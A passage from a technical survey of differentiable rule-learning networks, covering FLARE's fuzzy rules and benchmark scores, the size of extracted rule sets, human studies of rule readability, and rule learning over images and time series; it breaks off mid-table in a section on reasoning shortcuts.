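In a game about opening doors along a corridor, 26 of 32 training runs succeeded, and 25 of those became programs that finished in the fewest possible steps. The other successful run shows how thresholding can fail. One of its "or" nodes had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, and in one situation only the condition with the weight of 0.76 was true.

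| | Weights | Sum inside the node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before thresholding | 1.29, 0.76, 4.33 | −1.3 | false |
| After thresholding | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | true |

The weakest condition became as powerful as the strongest, so the program called for two actions at once.

If a network is successfully converted into a program, people can edit what the agent does. When Baugh and colleagues changed the corridor game so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it, they rewrote a few rules and converted the program back into a network. The edited agent finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining, whereas an ordinary network trained on the original game failed. The blackjack program would be much harder to edit because it has 37 rules and 201 statements that set the probabilities of each action. A plain lookup table for the game would need fewer than 300 entries.

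### Points for partly true rules

FLARE stands for Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence. By default, it divides each numerical column into seven overlapping labels, such as "young" and "young adult" for age. The labels are fuzzy, so a person can be 0.92 "young" and 0.08 "young adult". A rule has up to three conditions, and its truth is the product of theirs. Each rule also has a number of points for each class, which can be negative:

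```
score of a class  =  starting score
                     + sum over all rules of (points × truth)
```

The model predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, one score is enough. The next table shows how a small version of FLARE classified a woman in a US census dataset. She is 27, has a master's degree, has never married and works 40 hours a week. A positive total means the model predicts an income of at most $50,000.

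| Rule | Points | Truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | – | −1.13 |
| Listed as "not in family" | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
| Age is young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Education is postgraduate | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Age is young or younger, never married, and hours are fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Hours are low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
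| Age is young adult | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| 28 other rules, each at most 0.10 true | – | – | +0.47 |
| Total (before rounding) | – | – | +2.85 |

FLARE uses gradient grafting to choose the columns and labels, so it trains with the same definite choices it uses afterwards. The model consists of the rules, their points and the label boundaries. Replacing the fuzzy conditions with ordinary true-or-false ones would create a different model, whose accuracy and fidelity would need separate tests.

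### Scores on two collections of datasets

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared 20 classifiers on 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18, a public benchmark, and on the 38 classification tasks in TabArena, a newer one. On CC18, they tuned the classifiers with the same limits on time and number of attempts. On TabArena, they used default settings and scored two-class tasks with a different measure, ROC AUC. This is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

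| Classifier | Type | CC18, macro-F1 | TabArena, ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | gradient-boosted trees | 78.78 | 0.850 |
| EBM | sum of effects of single columns and pairs | 77.86 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | many decision trees | 77.80 | 0.828 |
| FLARE | rule network | 77.67 | 0.825 |
| RuleFit | weighted rules and columns | 74.40 | 0.817 |
| FLARE, small version | rule network | 74.00 | 0.794 |
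| Logistic regression | weighted columns | 73.72 | 0.817 |
| CART | single decision tree | 73.48 | 0.668 |
| RRL | rule network | 69.99 | 0.767 |
| RIPPER | classical rule learner | 66.59 | 0.654 |
| DR-Net | rule network | 66.08 | 0.628 |
| NeuRules | rule network | 65.83 | 0.739 |

FLARE beat every other rule network by a wide margin. On CC18, RRL did not outperform it on any dataset, and even FLARE's small version scored 4 points higher than RRL. FLARE's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of random forests on both benchmarks.

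The other rule networks did poorly. On CC18, logistic regression and a single decision tree both scored higher than RRL, DR-Net and NeuRules. The decision tree did worse than RRL and NeuRules on TabArena, so its advantage depends on the datasets, settings and measure. (RIPPER and DR-Net are at a disadvantage on TabArena because they output only a class, not a score for ranking cases.)

FLARE also compares less well on TabArena, where CatBoost had a lower error on all 38 tasks and EBM had a lower error on 37. FLARE had a lower error than logistic regression on 21 tasks and a higher one on 17, a difference that could be due to chance. EBM is an especially relevant comparison because it is also readable, since each prediction is a sum of effects that can be plotted. Anyone who wants an accurate, readable model but doesn't need if-then rules has good reason to try EBM before FLARE.

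### Who ran the comparison

These comparisons come from FLARE's own designers, who had to adapt some of the rival methods. For example, they trained a separate copy of DR-Net for each class on datasets with several classes. They also included the option to give rare classes more weight, which tends to help macro-F1, when tuning FLARE but not when tuning RRL. The gap of almost 8 points on CC18 may therefore be partly due to the setup. FLARE's advantage still looks secure, since it also had a lower error than RRL on every TabArena task.

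Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez chose FLARE's components by comparing versions on the same 42 CC18 datasets they used for the final scores, which could make those scores too favourable. TabArena is a better check, although seven of its datasets share names with CC18 datasets. The TabArena scores for boosted trees, random forests, EBM and logistic regression are the most independent figures in the table because they come from the benchmark's own published results.

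Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that RRL outperformed competing interpretable methods on nine small and four large datasets. The CC18 results show that RRL's advantage over simple methods does not hold in general, though they don't directly contradict the 2021 findings, because the datasets and competing methods differ.

### Small and large versions

The default version of FLARE averages eight models with 120 rules each. Only about 269 of the 960 rules are distinct. All eight models use the same labels, so merging them gives a single list of rules with points. The next table gives results on CC18 without tuning, which is why the largest version scores 77.24 instead of 77.67.

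| Models and rules per model | Different rules kept | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 18 | 72.04 |
| 1 × 40 (the small version) | 33 | 74.00 |
| 1 × 120 | 67 | 74.94 |
| 1 × 250 | 106 | 75.03 |
| 8 × 31 | 107 | 76.25 |
| 1 × 500 | 163 | 75.06 |
| 8 × 120 (the default) | 269 | 77.24 |

The small version keeps most of the accuracy with about an eighth of the rules, which average only 1.4 conditions each. RuleFit scores about the same but needs 378 rules. Beyond about 70 rules, enlarging a single model hardly improves the score, but averaging several models does improve it. Averaging lowers the score when very few rules are allowed. For example, eight models with five rules each scored only 70.62.

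### Better weights or better rules?

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested where the accuracy of rule networks comes from. They took the rules found by four published learners and fitted new weights to them with logistic regression, then did the same with an equal number of random rules for each learner. The scores come from CC18 with default settings, so they are lower than the tuned scores above.

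| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 |
| RL-Net (ordered rule list) | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 |
| GradTree (decision tree) | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 |

New weights improved the average for every learner, though DR-Net's gain could be due to chance. RRL gained the most, even though it already had a weighted final layer. Some of the improvement may have come from balancing the classes in the logistic regression, which suits macro-F1.

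The paper claims that random rules with learned weights are more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner it tests. In the right-hand column, random rules did worse than each learner as published, so the claim rests on two other experiments. Thirty random decision trees, with up to 960 end points serving as rules, scored 72.24. FLARE scored 71.26 when it kept 100 random rules and learned only their points. The claim is therefore true of those sets of rules, but not of random rules in general.

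Searching for good rules still raised the score of a single FLARE model with 100 rules from 71.26 to 73.62. The search matters even more for anyone who wants to learn from the rules themselves. In four artificial tasks, each class followed a known combination of conditions, and FLARE scored 100 with or without the search. The rules found by a simplified version of FLARE included 90% of the true combinations with the search and 42% without it. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network has found the rules that generated the data, because its weights can make up for the wrong rules.

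### Reading one rule in a weighted sum

The small model from the census example shows why a single FLARE rule can mislead. One of its 35 rules reads

```
capital gain is high   →   +3.42 towards an income of at most $50,000
```

This is the model's strongest evidence for a low income. But consider a married white executive of "mature" age with a very high level of education, long working hours and a high capital gain. If all these conditions are fully true, his score is

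```
−1.13 + 3.42 − 0.73 − 0.77 − 0.76 − 0.59  =  −0.56
```

The model predicts an income above $50,000 because four weaker rules and the negative starting score together outweigh the 3.42 points. The rule "if capital gain is high, then income is at most $50,000" is therefore not sound, as defined earlier, for the model.

The neighbouring label, "very high" capital gain, has the opposite effect and adds 3.94 points towards a high income. Someone halfway between the two labels gets half of each score, for a total of −0.26, so two of the model's strongest rules almost cancel out.

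An auditor looking for the effect of sex could also be misled. The rule "sex is female" is worth only 0.33 points. Another rule gives 2.36 points to women the census lists as "unmarried", so the difference between women and men in that group is 2.69 points. Both rules are in the list, but the auditor has to find every rule that mentions sex and add up the points.

Making FLARE's rules easier to read in isolation lowers its accuracy. Adding up only the ten largest contributions to each decision lowered it by about one point on average, and using only the five rules with the highest truth lowered it by 3.17 points. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez let each rule support only one class, as in a classical if-then rule, the score fell by 5 to 28 points on the three datasets they tried with more than two classes.

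The evaluation of FLARE did not measure whether people understand its rules, or whether retraining from a different seed produces similar ones. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds, but the rules may vary much more. Merging eight models raised the score by 2.4 points, and averaging helps only when the models make different mistakes.

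## How large do learned rule sets become, and can people read them?

Some rule networks produce a few dozen short rules, while describing others exactly would take millions. People can use small rule sets. In one experiment, participants worked with up to ten rules without a clear loss of accuracy, although each extra rule slowed them by about a second. In another experiment, however, explanations built from a seven-rule program made players worse at a simple game.

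Growth comes from three sources: the number of candidate rules, the combinations needed to describe a model that counts, and the rewriting of a layered circuit as a flat list. Having many candidate rules mainly adds computation, while the other two can also lengthen the text a person has to read.

### Millions of candidates

The Freebase benchmark FB15K-237 has 237 relations. At each step of a chain, a DRUM model can follow a relation forwards, follow it backwards, or stay where it is by using the identity relation. That makes 2 × 237 + 1 = 475 options. For chains of three steps, the number of candidates is

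```
475 × 475 × 475 = 107,171,875     for each head predicate
```

Some of these sequences amount to the same rule, because the identity step can come at different points, but 106,721,575 different rules remain.

The model never lists these rules. With three sub-models, it stores only 3 × 3 × 475 = 4,275 weights for each head predicate. If the weights at each step sum to one, so do the confidences of all the sequences in a sub-model. Confidences across the three sub-models then total 3, so fewer than 3,000 rules can have a confidence above 0.001. Readers never see the millions of weaker rules, though these still add to the model's scores.

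Feldstein, Phillips and Tsamoura (2024) point out in *Efficiently Learning Probabilistic Logical Models by Cheaply Ranking Mined Rules* that the cost of searching explicitly for rules grows exponentially with the length of the rules and the number of relations. They put the practical limit at about 1,000 facts for older symbolic methods and about 10,000 for neural ones. Their own symbolic system, SPECTRUM, looks only for patterns that recur in the data, then ranks the resulting rules by how often they are right and how much of the data they account for. They report that it handles about a million facts. Because SPECTRUM learns directly from the data, its rules do not describe a neural network.

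### Exact rules for a model that counts

Multipath rules, which can require several separate paths between two entities, describe any DRUM model exactly. To find them all, the extraction algorithm has to try every combination of path counts. Suppose that ten kinds of two-step path support a prediction, each with a confidence of 0.2, and that the prediction threshold is 0.5. Three paths are enough, so the algorithm counts each kind from zero to three:

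```
4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations to check
```

Of these, 1,048,510 contain at least three paths and pass the threshold. Nearly all are redundant, because whenever a rule that requires more than three paths derives a fact, some rule with exactly three paths derives it too. A program of 220 rules would therefore derive the same facts. In English, one sentence could state the whole program as "predict the fact if there are at least three paths of these ten kinds". The length of a rule set depends partly on whether its language has a short way to write "at least three".

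This example is easy to simplify because all ten confidences are equal. In a trained model they are unequal, and a softmax gives every possible chain some weight. With 237 relations and two-step chains, the number of combinations would have more than 135,000 digits, even if the algorithm never counted beyond three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multipath rules may be hard to interpret because they contain so many conditions, and they hope to develop algorithms that favour shorter rules.

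### Circuits as flat lists

A parity circuit outputs true when an odd number of its inputs are 1. For 20 input bits, it needs 19 XOR gates, because the first gate combines two bits and each of the others brings in one more.

Rewriting this circuit as a flat list of rules whose conditions use only input bits requires one rule for every pattern with an odd number of 1s. Each rule must mention all 20 bits, because changing any one of them reverses the answer. Half of the 2²⁰ patterns are odd, so the list has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules and almost 10.5 million conditions.

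Invented predicates avoid this explosion by giving names to intermediate results:

```
odd2 ← bit1, not bit2
odd2 ← not bit1, bit2
odd3 ← odd2, not bit3
odd3 ← not odd2, bit3
```

Continuing to `odd20` takes 38 rules with two conditions each. The layered and flattened versions both match the circuit perfectly, but only the layered one is short enough to read. Parity is an extreme case, since a circuit that checks whether all 20 bits are 1 flattens to a single rule. For image circuits with tens of millions of gates, even the layered version is far too long to read.

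### Rule counts on real data

A rule count means little without the number of conditions per rule and the accuracy at that size, and few studies of rule networks report all three. All three are available for FLARE's small version, which has 33 rules averaging 1.4 conditions and a macro-F1 of 74.00 on 42 tabular datasets. They are also available for Morris and colleagues' monotonic networks, which have 3,042 sound rules with two conditions and an accuracy of 66.9% on WordNet data with exceptions.

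The second count may be higher than the number of rules a person needs to read. If `p(X) ← q(X)` is sound, adding any other condition to its body gives another sound rule, which derives nothing new. A list of all sound rules can therefore be much longer than the shortest program that reaches the same conclusions.

Similar redundancy appears among the rules that Wang and colleagues print for SMDRUM, the version of DRUM that can combine different kinds of evidence but cannot count. One of its highest-scoring long rules for family relations is

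```
sister(X,Y) ← sister(X,Z), sister(Z,Y), sister(X,W), brother(Y,W)
```

SMDRUM's top ten also includes a rule with only the first two of these conditions, so the longer rule never adds a conclusion. A long rule for `brother` is redundant in the same way. Wang and colleagues consider many of the long rules irrelevant in practice and a sign of overfitting. Deleting a redundant rule does not affect fidelity, so it is a sensible first step before riskier shortening.

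### The cost of shorter rule sets

Penalizing rule length during training produces a different model, which may be less accurate, but its rules can still match it. If someone instead prunes the rules after training and keeps using the original network, the network's accuracy stays the same, but the rules may become less faithful to it.

Deleting a whole rule from a Datalog program after training can leave some of the network's predictions unexplained, but it cannot make the program unsound. Deleting a condition can make the program unsound, because the rule then applies more often. For example, dropping the condition about contact with a flu patient from the longer diagnosis rule turns it back into the rule that wrongly derives tuberculosis. For an auditor who needs to find every way a network might approve a forbidden payment, deleting conditions is still safer than deleting rules, because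 it keeps every approval that the original rules derived, though it may add false alarms.

Length penalties like ILASP3's can remove rare exceptions. If an exception takes a rule of length 4 and prevents a single mistake with a penalty of 2, the learner will leave it out. This is reasonable when the example is mislabelled, but if the exception prevents a serious error, the designer has to give that example a larger penalty.

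Designers can also set a hard limit on the number of rules. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early chess-learning system whose designers allowed only about seven rules per predicate, based on a supposed limit of human short-term memory. ∂ILP allows two rules per predicate, though a system can get around such limits by inventing extra predicates.

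Restricting what the model can compute also keeps its rules short, but it can lower accuracy, as it did for MMDRUM. MMDRUM's average area under the precision-recall curve was about 2 points lower than DRUM's on Freebase, 8 lower on NELL-995 and 9 lower on WordNet. The two were level on family relations. This measure covers all prediction thresholds, so a poor choice of threshold can't fully explain MMDRUM's loss.

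RRL and GLIDR allow "or" inside a rule's body, which shortens the list of rules without changing what can be derived from it. The reader still has to work out which combinations matter, as in GLIDR's rule for nieces.

Invented predicates don't reduce fidelity either, but readers have to learn what each one means. Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs with many of them are less readable.

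### One explanation per prediction

Perhaps nobody needs to read the whole rule set. A patient or loan applicant mostly wants to know why the system made a particular decision, and the rule behind that decision may be short even if the full list is long. Wang and colleagues' method for a fixed dataset explains individual predictions in this way, but the multipath rule for a single prediction can still be long because it includes every kind of path that supports it.

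Even when a model is simple, the explanations people read off it can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, according to *No silver bullet*. Suppose a lender uses an ordered list of ten rules, each of which refuses the loan on one ground, and stops at the first that applies. An applicant passes the first nine checks and fails the tenth because of a low income. The path through the list gives ten conditions, nine of which are only that an earlier rule did not apply. But low income alone guarantees refusal, because if any earlier rule had applied, it would have refused the loan too. The article's remedy is to compute an explanation from which no condition can be removed, which a computer can do very efficiently for decision trees and ordered rule lists.

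A sound rule that explains one decision also covers every future case that meets its conditions, but the system may do anything in other cases. Suppose a system has 10,000 rules and uses one for each decision. An auditor who reads the explanations of 500 decisions sees at most 500 rules, so at least 95% remain unread. One of them could approve a forbidden payment, particularly if no such payment has come up yet. Explanations of single predictions can therefore help someone challenge a decision, but they can't show an auditor that the system never takes a particular action.

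### Reading up to ten rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They hand-wrote rule sets about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. With the rules on screen, participants did three tasks: working out the system's recommendation, checking a suggested one, and deciding whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right suggestion wrong or a wrong one right.

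The experiments varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the length of their conclusions, the number of intermediate concepts, and how often the relevant terms appeared. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions and spent at most five minutes on each question. The table gives the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly.

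| Change to the rule set | Medical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.17 seconds | +1.01 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.35 seconds | +1.57 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.04 seconds | +5.88 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.00 seconds | −7.93 seconds |
| One more repetition of relevant terms | +1.90 seconds | +0.88 seconds |

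Intermediate concepts had the clearest effect, which was statistically significant in both versions. The published p-values suggest that the effects of extra rules and longer conclusions passed the study's strict test only in the medical version, although the paper's text names the recipe version instead. Repetition had no significant effect in either.

Participants were faster when the rules spelled out each concept instead of naming it, even though this made the rules longer. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. The result suggests that invented predicates may slow readers down, but the set-up may have favoured writing concepts out. According to the technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants needed every concept to reach the right answer, and each name appeared only twice in the rules that used it.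 A name that replaces the same long condition in 50 rules might save far more time than it adds.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the medical version of the experiment on rule-set size, the odds of correctly answering a question about a changed fact were about a quarter of the odds of correctly working out a recommendation. In the recipe version, they were less than a fifth. Questions about changed facts are important for fairness because an auditor may want to know whether a decision would change if the applicant's sex or race were different.

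These results come from people who had already shown they could follow simple logic, reading sets of at most ten rules. They don't show how well anyone would understand FLARE's 33 rules, let alone thousands. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other features that may make rules hard to follow, including the number of different attributes and the overlap between rules, but notes that their effects haven't been fully studied. It also cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people understood separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than ordered "if, else if" lists, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't.

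Lage and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand, and one in which more complete explanations gave people a more accurate picture of a recommendation system. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* used human responses to choose between accurate models and found signs that different measures of simplicity suited different datasets. A designer who minimises only the number of rules may therefore not get the most readable rule set.

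Readability can also be measured by asking users for their opinions. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a study of breast-cancer radiotherapy in which participants judged three ways of presenting a patient's risk: the rules that applied, a radar chart, and a list of factors with percentages. Such ratings can help in choosing a display, but they don't test whether people can predict what the model will do.

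### Learned programs as teaching material

A stricter test is whether a learned program improves people's performance. Donald Michie called a system that passes it an "ultra-strong" learner. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this with programs from Metagol, the symbolic system that ∂ILP's designers used for comparison. According to Ai and colleagues, people classified new examples better after seeing a program learned from the training examples. In a separate experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on a program's complexity and on whether all its predicates had meaningful names. A rule network that invents predicates usually gives them arbitrary names, so a person may have to rename them before the program is useful to readers.

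Ai and colleagues then looked for cases where learned rules do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources so participants would not recognise it. A symbolic learner called MIPlain produced a program for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two is to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. A pair means holding two of the three places needed to win, with the third still free.

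Participants chose moves in 15 positions, had a short training session, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the same positions. During training, everyone saw which moves were correct, and half also received explanations based on the program, in English with pictures of the board. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
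|---|---|
| One | No clear difference |
| Two | Better than learning without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on useful explanations. The first comes from treating a learner as someone who searches through possible programs. If there are m templates for rules, p known predicates and up to j conditions per rule, the number of programs with n rules is

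```
m^n × p^((1 + j)·n)
```

The game's four templates, two predicates and two conditions allow 1,024 programs of two rules, about a million of four rules and 34 billion of seven. In written descriptions of their strategies, online participants rarely covered more than two rules and students rarely more than four. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, and nobody in either group gave a high-quality description of it.

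The second limit is on the effort of applying a program, which Ai and colleagues estimate by adding up the symbols at every step a person would have to work through. A program exceeds this limit if it takes as much effort as a solution that uses only the basic rules of the game. For winning in one move, the learned program is no easier to apply than the basic solution, so they expected no benefit and found none. The program for winning in two moves is easier to apply because the player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply. It could use this shortcut because the researchers had supplied a predicate for counting pairs.

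The experiment is better evidence that rule-based explanations can do harm than that these exact limits hold. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from the same groups whose scores they used to test it, and the small sample could explain why they found no benefit for winning in one move. In the student group, the main analysis found no clear effect, but only two people without explanations and seven with them remained in it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect.

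The two sets of experiments also test different uses of rules. Lage and colleagues' participants could look at the rules while answering, whereas Ai and colleagues' players had to learn a strategy and apply it later. An auditor with a printed rule set is more like Lage and colleagues' participants, so a limit of two to four rules would be too strict for auditing. That limit is more relevant to a doctor or pilot who has to remember how a system behaves.

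Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complicated strategies in smaller parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps the two limits and examines teaching order. It attributes the advantage of one order over another to people needing fewer examples.

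## What happens when the input is images or text?

Rules apply to symbols, so before a rule such as "stop if there is a red light" can use a camera image, a perception network has to convert the pixels into symbols such as `red_light`. People can read the rule but usually not the perception network. If that network outputs `red_light` for something else, the rules can match the rest of the model exactly and still mislead readers. Most systems reduce this risk by training the perception network on human labels. A few learn their own symbols, mainly on handwritten digits, coloured shapes and time series.

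### Where the readable part begins

A rule system for images has two parts:

```
image  →  perception network  →  symbols  →  rules  →  answer
```

Extraction normally covers only the step from symbols to answer, and the rules can be sound and complete for that step regardless of how the symbols were produced. Soundness and completeness therefore don't cover concept grounding, the link between a symbol in a rule and what the perception network detects when it outputs that symbol. Marra and colleagues point out that such explanations are "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation" but don't explain how the neural part produced its symbols.

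A formal proof about a rule does not cover the perception step that supplies the rule's inputs. A solver can prove that a car always stops when `red_light` is true, but not that `red_light` is set correctly from the camera image. Logic-gate networks avoid this split between perception and rules because their gates work directly on pixels, but those gates have no human-readable names.

### ∂ILP on handwritten digits

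Evans and Grefenstette trained an image network to recognise digits, froze it, and connected it to ∂ILP. For a picture of a 2, the network might give `image(2)` a value of 0.8, and `image(4)` and `image(5)` 0.1 each. Soft forward chaining then treats these as partly true facts. The only labels used to learn the rules were answers to the task, such as whether the digit was even. On that task, ∂ILP invented two predicates that amount to "even" and "odd", and defined each in terms of the other.

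In a harder task, ∂ILP was given two images of digits and had to learn to tell whether the left digit was smaller. Evans and Grefenstette removed some pairs of digits from the training data, so it might contain no picture of a 2 beside a picture of a 4. An ordinary neural network did worse as they removed more pairs. It could be trained on examples showing that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4, yet fail to infer that 2 is less than 4. ∂ILP still did well with 70% of the pairs missing, although some runs failed because of their starting weights.

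The image network's accuracy limited the score. The network read each digit correctly about 98% of the time, so it read both digits correctly in about 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% of cases. If a rule needed ten readings, all ten would be right only about 82% of the time, assuming independent errors.

The same task also produced some rules that were much easier to read than others. One program defined "less than" as a textbook might: a number is less than its successor, and the relation carries over from one pair to the next. Another listed the successive numbers above the left digit and checked whether the right digit was among them. Both are correct, but the second is harder to understand.

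Evans and Grefenstette list two ways their setup falls short of learning from raw images. The image network had already been trained on digit labels, and they wrote the conversion from its outputs to symbols by hand, using their knowledge that each picture shows exactly one digit.

### αILP and scenes with several objects

αILP, from 2023, extends the approach to scenes that contain several objects. A perception network first finds the objects and their attributes. A converter then turns its outputs into facts with probabilities, such as `color(obj3,red)`. A search proposes candidate rules, and gradient descent gives them weights.

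People supply much of the vocabulary before rule learning starts. The perception network learns from generated scenes in which every object is labeled. The user also defines how to calculate the probability of each fact, and trains any adjustable calculation, such as how near two objects must be to count as "close by".

One of αILP's tests used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with deliberately misleading patterns in the training images. For example, large cubes are always grey in those images, so a classifier may learn to detect grey instead of large cubes. According to *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023), αILP generated its candidate rules for this test from 500 positive examples, starting from a rule that required only that the image contain two objects.

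That paper also introduced a successor, NEUMANN. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports that NEUMANN was highly accurate on CLEVR-Hans when its perception network had been pre-trained on scenes of the same kind, and much less accurate without it. NEUMANN therefore avoided the trap partly because of its pre-trained perception network, and a new domain might have no such network.

### Label leakage

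Some researchers call this reliance on labelled symbols label leakage, although in machine learning the term usually means that information about the correct answers has slipped into the inputs. In the even-number task, the task labels are "even" and "odd". If the perception network has learned from pictures labelled 0 to 9, someone has already supplied the symbols that the rules use.

In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with NeurRL, which learns rules about time series such as heart recordings. NeurRL cuts each series into short pieces, compresses them with a neural network and groups similar pieces into clusters, which serve as symbols. Each condition in a rule is that a particular cluster appears in a particular part of the series. The system trains the clusters and the rules together, and the only label on each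 series is the class of the whole series.

One learned rule for heart recordings requires a piece of the signal from a certain cluster in one region and a piece from another cluster in the next. A person can look at the pieces in each cluster and translate the rule as "the signal falls between points 15 and 25, then rises between points 30 and 40". The rule matched 89% of the recordings in the target class, and 83% of all the recordings it matched belonged to that class.

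Gao and colleagues report the accuracy of both the network and its extracted rules on 13 datasets and compare them with SSSL, a 2019 method that looks for characteristic shapes in the data.

| Dataset | SSSL | NeurRL, network | NeurRL, extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 79.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Lighting7 | 79.6% | 87.8% | 73.7% |
| OSU leaf | 83.5% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Trace | 100% | 90.5% | 83.3% |
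| Average of all 13 | 85.9% | 89.1% | 84.2% |

The discretisation gap averages about 5 points, but it is 14 on Lighting7, so the rules describe the network poorly there. The network beat SSSL on average, but the rules did not. The comparison includes no ordinary neural network. The rules' scores may also be too high, because Gao and colleagues used the test data to decide which rules were precise enough to keep.

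NeurRL can also learn to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 0. The resulting rules test whether small strips of pixels are dark in certain places. They show which areas matter, but they contain no concept such as "vertical stroke" that a person could apply to other images.

### First-order rules from unlabelled images

NeurRL's rules describe one input at a time. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, a system that extends the clustering idea to relations between images. γILP uses a pre-trained image network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then clusters the lists. For digits, the researchers set the number of clusters to ten.

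γILP receives facts such as `succ(image1,image2)`, which states that the digit in the second picture is one more than the digit in the first. It found complete and correct rules for predecessor, odd, even and "less than". It did not find complete rules for divisibility by three or five within the time limit, because those rules need at least four and six variables.

γILP replaces labels for objects with labels for relations, which helps when the relations are easier to obtain. No individual picture has a digit label, but the facts contain much of the same information, because someone has to know which digits two pictures show before writing that one follows the other. Nine such facts, running from 0 to 9, would be enough to put all ten clusters in order.

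A rule from another experiment shows a further difficulty. The system saw digits in the order 0, 5, 1, 5, 2, 5 and so on, and had to describe the pictures in even positions, all of which show a 5. It learned

```
target(X) ← before8(X,Y), before10(X,Y), target(Y)
```

where `before8(X,Y)` means that X comes eight places before Y. Read as an ordinary rule, this can never apply, because no picture comes both eight and ten places before the same picture. It works in γILP because X and Y stand for clusters. Some 5s are eight places apart and others are ten places apart, so both conditions hold for the cluster of 5s. The rule is precise inside γILP but would derive nothing in a standard logic program, so anyone who wants to deploy it has to deploy the clusters' way of matching too.

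Gao and colleagues also tested γILP on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of coloured shapes. In this test, γILP receives no relations and learns rules with unnamed predicates. A language model then proposes names based on the pictures in each cluster. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of γILP (one with a vision transformer to process the images, one with an autoencoder), a vision transformer alone, and two language models given the same examples.

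| Pattern | γILP, transformer | γILP, autoencoder | Transformer alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of matching shapes, one pair also matching in colour | 75% | 64% | 63% | 46% | 67% |
| At least one red object | 100% | 77% | 80% | 100% | 38% |
| At least one triangle | 100% | 77% | 90% | 100% | 78% |

These tests are small, with 30 pictures for training and 30 for testing, and each score is the best of ten runs. Random guessing would typically get about 64% in the best of ten runs, so several scores in the top row are no better than chance.

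The naming step can also make the rules broader and simpler than the ones the network learned. For the two-pair pattern, γILP learned one rule about triangles of different colours and another about circles of different colours. Gao and colleagues merged the proposed names into a single rule, which requires only two objects with the same shape and different colours. This rule also covers squares, which neither original rule covered. It leaves out the second pair too, so it accepts pictures that do not fit the pattern.

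### Right answers from the wrong symbols

When a system learns its symbols and rules together, the symbols need not keep their usual meanings. Evans and Grefenstette saw this when they let ∂ILP learn to turn the image network's internal values into digits. When the task was to recognise zero, it identified zeros reliably but didn't tell the other digits apart. When the task was to recognise two equal digits, it sometimes read every 1 as a 2 and vice versa.

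The most striking case was the predecessor relation. The system had to recognise when the second digit was one less than the first, and it learned to read each digit n as 9 − n. In simplified form, its rule was then

```
target ← image1(X), image2(Y), succ(X,Y)
```

Suppose the pictures show 5 and 4, and the system reads them as 4 and 5. Since 5 is the successor of 4, the rule gives the right answer, as it will for every pair of correctly recognised pictures. The rule therefore matches the network perfectly, but a person who reads `succ(X,Y)` in the usual way will conclude that the second digit must be one more than the first, which is the opposite of what the system detects.

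*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reasoning shortcuts" for such cases, in which a system reaches high accuracy using concepts with unintended meanings. This happens even when people write the rules themselves and the network learns only the symbols.

For example, suppose a network reads two digits between 0 and 3, a fixed rule adds them, and the training labels give only the sums. Suppose also that the network has learned to read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1.

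| Digits in the pictures | Used in training? | Correct sum | Network's reading | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
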